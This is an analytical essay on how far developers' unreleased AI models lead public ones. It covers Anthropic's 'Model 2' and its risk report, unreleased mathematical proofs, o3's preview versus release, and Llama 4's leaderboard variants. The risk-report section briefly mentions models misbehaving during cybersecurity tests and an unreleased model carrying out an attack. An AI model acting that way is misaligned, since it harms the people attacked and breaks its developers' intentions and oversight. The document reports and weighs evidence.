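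There is some support for this in Anthropic's own words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes the company as writing that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and "less capable in others". A model that was simply the next step up would not be expected to get worse at anything. (Though Mythos 5 did get worse at CoBench, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic trained it to be bad at research.)

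A broad improvement could also produce a small lead on AECI. If most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy, the improvement will be hard to see there, but a test that leaves out the easy problems can still show it. Both explanations fit the scores that Anthropic published. Scores by subject for Model 2 and Mythos 5, of the sort found in a system card, would help to tell them apart, because a specialised Model 2 should do no better than Mythos 5, or even worse, on hard tests outside its field.

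A bolder inference by thezvi, that Model 2 is "multiple releases ahead" for internal purposes, is less convincing. He presumes this because Anthropic compared Model 2 with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which he considers worth several ordinary releases. But Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2 fell short of that jump, which could be true whether the model was half a release ahead or three. The CoBench result is better evidence for a large internal lead, though it concerns one kind of task.

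Whether Model 2 is a specialist matters for more than its ranking. A customer who wants help with a contract or a holiday might barely notice the difference between it and Fable 5. But if its strength is in AI research, Anthropic benefits each time it trains another model, and publicly released models would reflect that benefit only later.

### Why Anthropic is not releasing it

Anthropic told reporters that it trains and tests many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, as part of its "standard R&D process," and that Model 2 is one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* includes this statement and also quotes Anthropic's report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic did not cite danger as the reason in either statement.

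The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, tracks AI incidents on a site that includes an AI-generated summary titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic will not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about cybersecurity and misalignment, which means an AI acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had said it had "no current plans" to release the model, which is weaker than a refusal, and did not give this reason.

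In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Axios put the rising risk and the unreleased model in one headline, and noted that OpenAI was delaying its own next model, Astra, because of Astra's cyber abilities. SiliconANGLE mentioned Model 2 just after noting that an unreleased Anthropic model had carried out one of the attacks, but didn't claim that they were the same model. A reader, or a program that writes summaries, could combine these facts into a story that Model 2 was too dangerous to sell.

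The change in the rating does not support that story very well. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still justified "very low" and that it chose the higher rating because it was less certain. It also retroactively raised its rating for February, when Model 2 played no part, to "low" after the discovery that filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractors.

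Safety may still have played a part. The reasons thezvi considers plausible include that Model 2 is too specialised to sell, that it is too capable or dangerous to release, and that selling it would help competitors catch up. He also thinks the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 would favour holding back an even stronger model. He presents all of these as conjectures.

Anthropic's own account is also incomplete. It calls Model 2 "exploratory", which suggests an abandoned experiment, but staff use the model heavily for everyday work. The label explains why Anthropic did not train Model 2 as a product, but not why it decided against turning it into one afterwards. The most likely reason may be that a release was not worth the effort. It would require the remaining safety tests, new filters and scarce computing capacity, for a model that is worse than Mythos 5 in some areas. The public evidence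 does not rule out a more worrying reason, but the decision makes sense without one.

### Tests that no longer register gains

In its discussion of Model 2, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, according to SiliconANGLE. But Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in ability. The company treats a doubling as an early warning that AI research may be about to speed up far more.

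Because so many tests are saturated, Model 2's small lead on AECI is weak evidence that its true lead is small. It does not show that the true lead is large, either. Outsiders who read that a new model is only slightly ahead should check how much room the tests left for a larger lead.

Anthropic has to rely more on other evidence, much of which comes from its own staff. Claude now writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its products, and Anthropic believes this makes its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. According to thezvi, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers think AI could fully replace junior employees within several months. People who work with a model every day can notice improvements that a test misses, but they may also misjudge how much time it saves them, as the inflated early claims about Mythos Preview showed.

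Outside review would help here, as it has before. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the August report too, but thezvi and The Next Web note that it had not done so.

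Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 judged the section on misalignment largely faithful but described part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. This is unusually open, but a review by a company's own model does not replace testing by an independent party with access to Model 2.

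### Model 2 and later releases

In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had ever trained. If that claim took unreleased models into account, Model 2 overtook Mythos 5 in the 36 days between the launch on 9 June and the end of the period that the risk report covers. A gain of 1.5 points in that time would be close to the normal pace of progress.

The first major release after that period was Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. Anthropic described it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it was probably not Model 2 under another name. The public heard of Model 2 on 14 August, when the information was 30 days old. That delay is nearly as long as the lead that the AECI conversion gives.

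Mythos 5.1 came out in September. Anthropic compared it with Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 when summarising its automated behaviour audit, so the summary doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 is connected to Model 2. Anthropic could keep its word about not releasing Model 2 and still train a later checkpoint of it into a product. It could also use Model 2 to write code and generate data for a separate model. Staff were already using it for both in July, so customers may benefit from Model 2 without ever being able to use it.

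## Mathematical results from models the public cannot use

Outsiders have to trust the scores Anthropic reports for Model 2 because they cannot run the tests themselves. But anyone with enough training, or the right software, can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that produced it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of mathematical results from unreleased models, including answers to two of the subject's most famous open problems. These results are good evidence that strong internal models exist, but much weaker evidence of how often those models succeed or how well they do other work.

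### Olympiad gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school pupils six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former Olympiad winners graded them independently. The model got full marks on five problems and no points for the sixth.

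OpenAI ran this test itself and did not disclose the cost. But the company did not choose the problems, and everyone knew how many there were, so the one failure was as visible as the five successes.

A few weeks later, in early August, OpenAI released a different model, GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) expected the gold-medal model to stay unreleased for months. It is unclear exactly when customers got comparable ability, but it was no later than April 2026. By then they could use GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on proofs from that year's American olympiad. The delay was at most about nine months, if a national contest is a fair substitute for the international one.

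### Ten problems in February and ten in August

Problems from research are a harder test, because nobody has written a marking scheme for them. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians compiled First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished work, and gave AI a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running an internal model on all ten. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company first claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one, leaving about five out of ten.

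The next announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, gave no such score. It reported results from an internal version of the company's next model, Astra, on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI called them "a selection". Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

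OpenAI released Astra in early September (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026), about five weeks after publishing the mathematical results. The released checkpoint may not have been the one that produced them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody could show whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each.

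On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a singularity. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model is "significantly more capable" than Astra and began training on 28 August. Four days later, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, staff set the unfinished model to work on all six open ones and a few other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

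Many copies of the model worked at once as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the related solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

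In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The Clay Institute's rules allow such a force, so the proof counts as an answer to its question. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can form a singularity without an outside force.

Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. If the proof passes, it has no logical gaps unless the kernel has a bug. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine notes.

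*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians who spoke to NPR two weeks later believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. The result had no formal recognition by 21 November, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (ETV Bharat, 2026). For its prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

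The model's share of the credit is disputed. The proof drew heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also spent most of a year on closely related problems. They worked with Claude and with OpenAI's Codex, where they kept their drafts. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and said he got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If the model learned from their drafts, the proof is still correct but is weaker evidence of what the model can discover by itself.

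### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) identifies it as the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. This time OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

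Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems suggests that the model solves about 9% of open problems. Using the 722 papers instead would give 18%, but a family can contain several papers about one discovery. The 9% figure is still rough, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant, which may leave out correct but minor ones, and some of the published results may be wrong.

The next day, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, a minimum for the error rate because few people could have read much of the collection by then. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For the rest, the evidence was the model's own argument and whatever checking OpenAI had done.

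An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. The panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company said it was working to release the model but gave no date. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, 80 days after the Navier–Stokes proof.

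### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, whose zeros encode how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. If this is true, there is a strict limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, the estimate for the first trillion whole numbers is about 37.6 billion primes, which is off by just 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

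On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim proofs every year and that almost all are wrong. This claimed proof passed its first serious checks within a day.

The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. They used several checking programs, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. They also ran the checks on an inert export, so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches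 the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which rules out his having proved an easier statement under the same name.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects his method to prove a still broader version, but nobody has confirmed that.

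Academic recognition will take much longer. In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award a prize for the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Lean can confirm the theorem but not how Alpöge and Claude found it. By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards the right setting over about six weeks, and Claude then supplied the decisive step. Only he and his colleagues can judge that division of credit. His note did not specify which version of Claude he used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article mainly about staff concerns, identifies it as an unreleased "research" version. The mathematics has passed unusually thorough checks, but the model's identity, which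 matters most for judging the internal frontier, rests on press reports.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, a human was able to solve the problem without AI, and Claude's proof would be somewhat weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

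### From one proof to a general ability

A verified proof establishes that a particular system, with its human help and computing power, solved a particular problem at least once. That is a firm minimum for what existed inside the company on that date. It is firmer than many benchmark scores, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody had answered. (The dispute over Buckmaster's drafts is about partial answers.)

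In its FrontierMath Erdős run, Epoch AI tested Astra on 68 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Under a fixed budget, Astra solved two, or 2.9%. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

Compare this with the ten results that OpenAI published in August, also from a version of Astra. A model that solves 2 problems in 68 needs about 340 problems to produce ten solutions:

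10 ÷ (2/68) = 340

OpenAI may have tried far fewer problems, or chosen ones that suited the model better. But a list of ten successes doesn't show whether the company tried 12 problems or 340.

| Run | Problems tried | Solved | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | 6 | 5 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | Probably at least 5 | Up to a week |
| *Ten advances*, August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 published | About $2,000 in tokens, each or in total |
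| Millennium problems, September 2026 | 6, plus a few others | 1, plus a related problem | Several million dollars |
| Manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 families published | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not disclosed | 1 | About six weeks with a mathematician |
| Epoch AI's Erdős run, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | The same limit throughout |
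| Epoch AI's Erdős run, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Over $220,000 |

Costs are just as easy to misread. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the August solutions would cost "roughly $2,000" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison took this as the cost per problem, though it could also mean the total for all ten. On his reading, it is not far from the $3,200 or so that Epoch AI spent per problem attempted. But Epoch AI solved only five problems, so once its failures are included, each solution cost about $44,000. OpenAI's figure covers only successful searches, so $44,000 is closer to what a mathematician with a list of open problems should budget per solution.

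The number of attempts also affects what a success means, because a system can be almost certain to solve a problem even though each attempt is almost certain to fail. If attempts are independent, as in the earlier example of retries on a benchmark, a method that works once in a thousand tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.995% chance in 10,000. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent and these figures do not describe them exactly.

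This is also why it is hard to tell how much of the Navier–Stokes success came from a better model and how much from more computing power. To find out, OpenAI would have to give Astra the same 10,000 agents and budget, and it does not mention such a trial in its account. The October manuscripts are better evidence about the model, since most came from one agent and a modest amount of computation. Measuring the gap between that model and Astra would still require Astra's results on the same 4,000 problems.

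Public models can do some of this work. In the weeks before the October release, Meta said that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model, through an ordinary chat window, to help write six papers solving five open problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge also came close to the Navier–Stokes result partly by using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, though it took them most of a year. A proof from an unreleased model therefore does not show that public models could not have contributed to the same result.

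A single failure is no more reliable as a guide to the frontier. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a partial result about the zeta function but could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and the company did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. Alpöge had a proof about three months later. He may have had a stronger model, a better approach or both.

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to take this seriously is that Lean can pick the one correct proof out of thousands of bad ones, so a system that is usually wrong can still be useful to a mathematician. A couple choosing among a thousand wedding plans would have to read the plans themselves.

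## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: the version tested was not the version released

The mathematical results came from models stronger than any on sale, but two products released in 2025 were weaker than the versions whose scores their developers had published under the same names. The o3 that OpenAI sold did much worse on two well-known tests than the o3 it had demonstrated four months earlier. Meta promoted Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from a version it did not release. Newer models overtook both long ago.

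### The o3 preview of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented an early version of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The nonprofit ARC Prize had tested it, at OpenAI's invitation, on the puzzles in its ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had struggled with them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

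The preview scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI chose both settings. The model produced six samples per puzzle in the first run and 1,024 in the second. ARC Prize could only guess how the system turned those samples into one answer.

The expensive run would have made a poor product because it cost an estimated $4,560 a puzzle. The cheaper run cost about $27 a puzzle, and a person would do the same puzzle for about $5. ARC Prize estimates the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI model.

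### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The same day, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released version differed from the one in the post. ARC Prize then tested the released version, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would still have been only 60%.

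The high setting has no usable score. The model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That is similar to the preview's score, but it is inflated because ARC Prize found that the puzzles a model finished first tended to be easier. Counting every missing answer as a failure would give about 30%, which is below the low setting's score and just as misleading. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

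| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, tested by ARC Prize | 75.7% (six samples per puzzle) | 41% (low setting) |
| ARC-AGI-1, tested by ARC Prize | 87.5% (1,024 samples per puzzle) | 53% (medium setting) |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could work with images, had less test-time compute available, and was tuned for chat and other product uses. The preview had trained on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice, while the released model had not trained on them directly. The scored puzzles were separate, so training on the practice puzzles was not cheating, but it may have helped. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much difference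 it made.

The published results neither confirm nor rule out that computation explains the whole gap. In December, 172 times as much computation raised the preview's score by 12 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the released model at medium would have needed roughly 20,000 times less computation than the preview's lower-compute run to fall 23 points behind it, which is hard to believe. But computation matters more at the low end. Going from low to medium raised the released model's score by 12 points, and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, it only doubled the cost. At 12 points per doubling, two doublings would cover the gap. To settle the question, someone would have to run the released model with the preview's computing budget.

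### FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original and very difficult mathematics problems. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. At the December presentation, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025).

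Epoch AI offered three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more test-time compute, or the difference may have come from the problems themselves, because OpenAI's result covered 180 problems and Epoch AI's covered 290. The last of these can be checked roughly. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Suppose the larger set contained all 180, and the model would have failed every one of the 110 additions. Its score on the larger set would then be:

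45 ÷ 290 ≈ 15.5%

That is still well above 10%, so the extra problems cannot explain the whole drop unless Epoch AI also changed many of the original ones.

OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch AI's later finding, according to BusinessGhana. The company had therefore not hidden the weaker result, but the stronger one made the headlines. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied that the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and everyday use, and that its results could differ from those of the demonstration, Candid.Technology reports. Those changes were sensible for a product, since hardly anyone would pay $4,560 to solve a puzzle, but they do not explain why OpenAI used the same name for two models with such different results.

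OpenAI's relationship with FrontierMath was also disputed. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and that Epoch AI should have been clearer about this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI also kept some problems back to test models independently. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, the ARC-AGI comparison is better evidence of how far the two versions differed, because an outside organisation ran both tests, whereas the 25% came from OpenAI testing its own model on questions it had paid for.

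### When the public caught up with the preview

The preview's best ARC-AGI score accurately measured OpenAI's internal frontier in December 2024, though it was a poor guide to the o3 that customers got in April. Customers could match that score about a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. It scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle, about 1/390 of the preview's cost, according to an ARC Prize note quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 72.8%, slightly less than the preview's cheaper run.

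Public models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves little room to measure further progress, and ARC Prize has moved on to harder versions. FrontierMath has changed even more. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on its main set, Tiers 1–3, in OpenAI's own test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 295 problems in the main set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scores higher on the new version, that the ranking is similar, and that Claude Fable 5 led at launch with 87%. o3's scores of 25% and 10% can't be compared directly with scores on the new version, because a wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

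OpenAI now discloses more about its settings. In a footnote to the GPT-5.2 results, it said it had used the highest reasoning effort available to programmers, in a research environment whose output might differ slightly from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT users on lower settings should therefore expect somewhat weaker results than those in the launch table.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The two versions of o3 came out four months apart, but Meta published a score for one version of Llama 4 Maverick on the same day it released another. Maverick is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. When Meta released it in early April 2025, the tested version ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

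LMArena's leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types in a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model uses these votes to estimate a strength *π*ᵢ for each model *i*, where the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). LMArena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

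Meta's announcement credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first wrote that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction because he had missed those words. The name of the leaderboard entry also included "Experimental". But heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta never said the result did not apply to the model people could download. (Despite its headline, heise also notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions.)

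LMArena then added the version Meta had released. According to The Decoder (2025), it ranked 32nd by 12 April, though many neighbouring models had nearly equal scores. AiNews quotes a Meta spokesperson describing the experimental version as "a chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena. Meta said it often tries different variants.

This explains how the experimental version could win so many votes, but not why Meta used its rating to advertise a different model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it had not expected Meta to interpret its policy this way, and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a custom model tuned to human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said it was changing its rules to require fair and reproducible evaluations.

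### Meta's 27 private variants

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a wider accusation against LMArena, that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once and did not have to publish the results. The researchers studied two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests of their own to look for models competing under false names. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta, all in March, just before the Llama 4 launch, and ten from Google. LMArena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta.

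Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they say that dissatisfaction with how Cohere was treated there prompted the study. They therefore had a stake in the findings, but anyone can check much of the data, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later published *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

The team also tested the leaderboard by entering the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The team then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

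LMArena objected that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. This is true. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models will often differ by 17. But this noise is a concern because a company that can enter many variants and publish only one can pick a variant that scored well by luck.

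### How choosing the best of 27 inflates a rating

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1400. Each variant receives a limited number of votes, so its measured rating differs from the true one by a random amount. Assume these errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of being measured above 1420, which is two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 gets there is much larger:

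1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 46%

The average result for the best variant takes a little more work. For the best of *n* errors to equal some value *x*, one error must land on *x* and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. Adding up every possible *x*, weighted by how likely this is, gives the expected maximum in standard deviations:

E(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. For 27 variants, the answer is about 2.0. With an error of 10 points, the company can expect its best variant to measure about 1420, although the model a customer gets would have a true rating of 1400. If LMArena retested that variant using only new votes, its expected rating would be 1400.

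| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard deviations | Gain with an error of 10 points | Gain with an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Most of the gain from testing extra variants comes from the first few, and going from 27 to 50 adds little. Collecting four times as many votes halves the error and so halves the gain.

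Real variants are unlikely to be equally good. If their true ratings are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the measurement error is still 10, then the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + 10²). The top scorer's expected lead over the average variant is twice that. A fraction *τ*² / (*τ*² + 10²) of that expected lead is real, and the rest is measurement error.

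| Spread of true ratings (*τ*) | Expected lead of the top scorer | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

The more the variants differ, the more a company gains by testing many of them, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. A company that releases the top scorer gives customers a model that LMArena's voters do prefer, although luck makes its rating a little too high. If the company advertises the top scorer's rating but releases another variant, customers don't get the improvement that the testing found.

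The second description fits Llama 4 better. In the Cohere experiments, neighboring models on the leaderboard were between three and four points apart. If the spacing was similar higher up, a drop from 2nd place to 32nd would be a little over 100 points, several times the gain that luck would give the best scorer among 27 equally good variants. The experimental Maverick was almost certainly better at winning votes than the released one, as Meta's description implies. It is not known whether Meta picked it from the 27 for its score.

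### The argument over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues gave much larger estimates than 20 points. They simulated a company testing many variants and summarised the result as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but elsewhere in the paper they gave about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures cannot describe the same situation, because testing more variants should never reduce the gain. By the formula above, measured ratings would vary by about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second.

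LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* criticizes the simulation for this reason, arguing that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, almost exactly what the first table shows for 50 equal variants with an error of five points. Much of the disagreement about luck is therefore about how noisy each rating is, which depends on the number of votes. LMArena's figure seems reasonable for a variant with thousands of votes, but too low for one with as few as Cohere's test models probably had.

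In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of variants and release the one with the best score. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 episode, in which LMArena had ranked a version that Meta did not release.

LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades once a released model collects new votes. How quickly it fades depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, an 11-point gain from the first 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, because the original votes, which were favorable by chance, still make up three-fifths of the total. After 27,000 new votes, the gain would be about one point.

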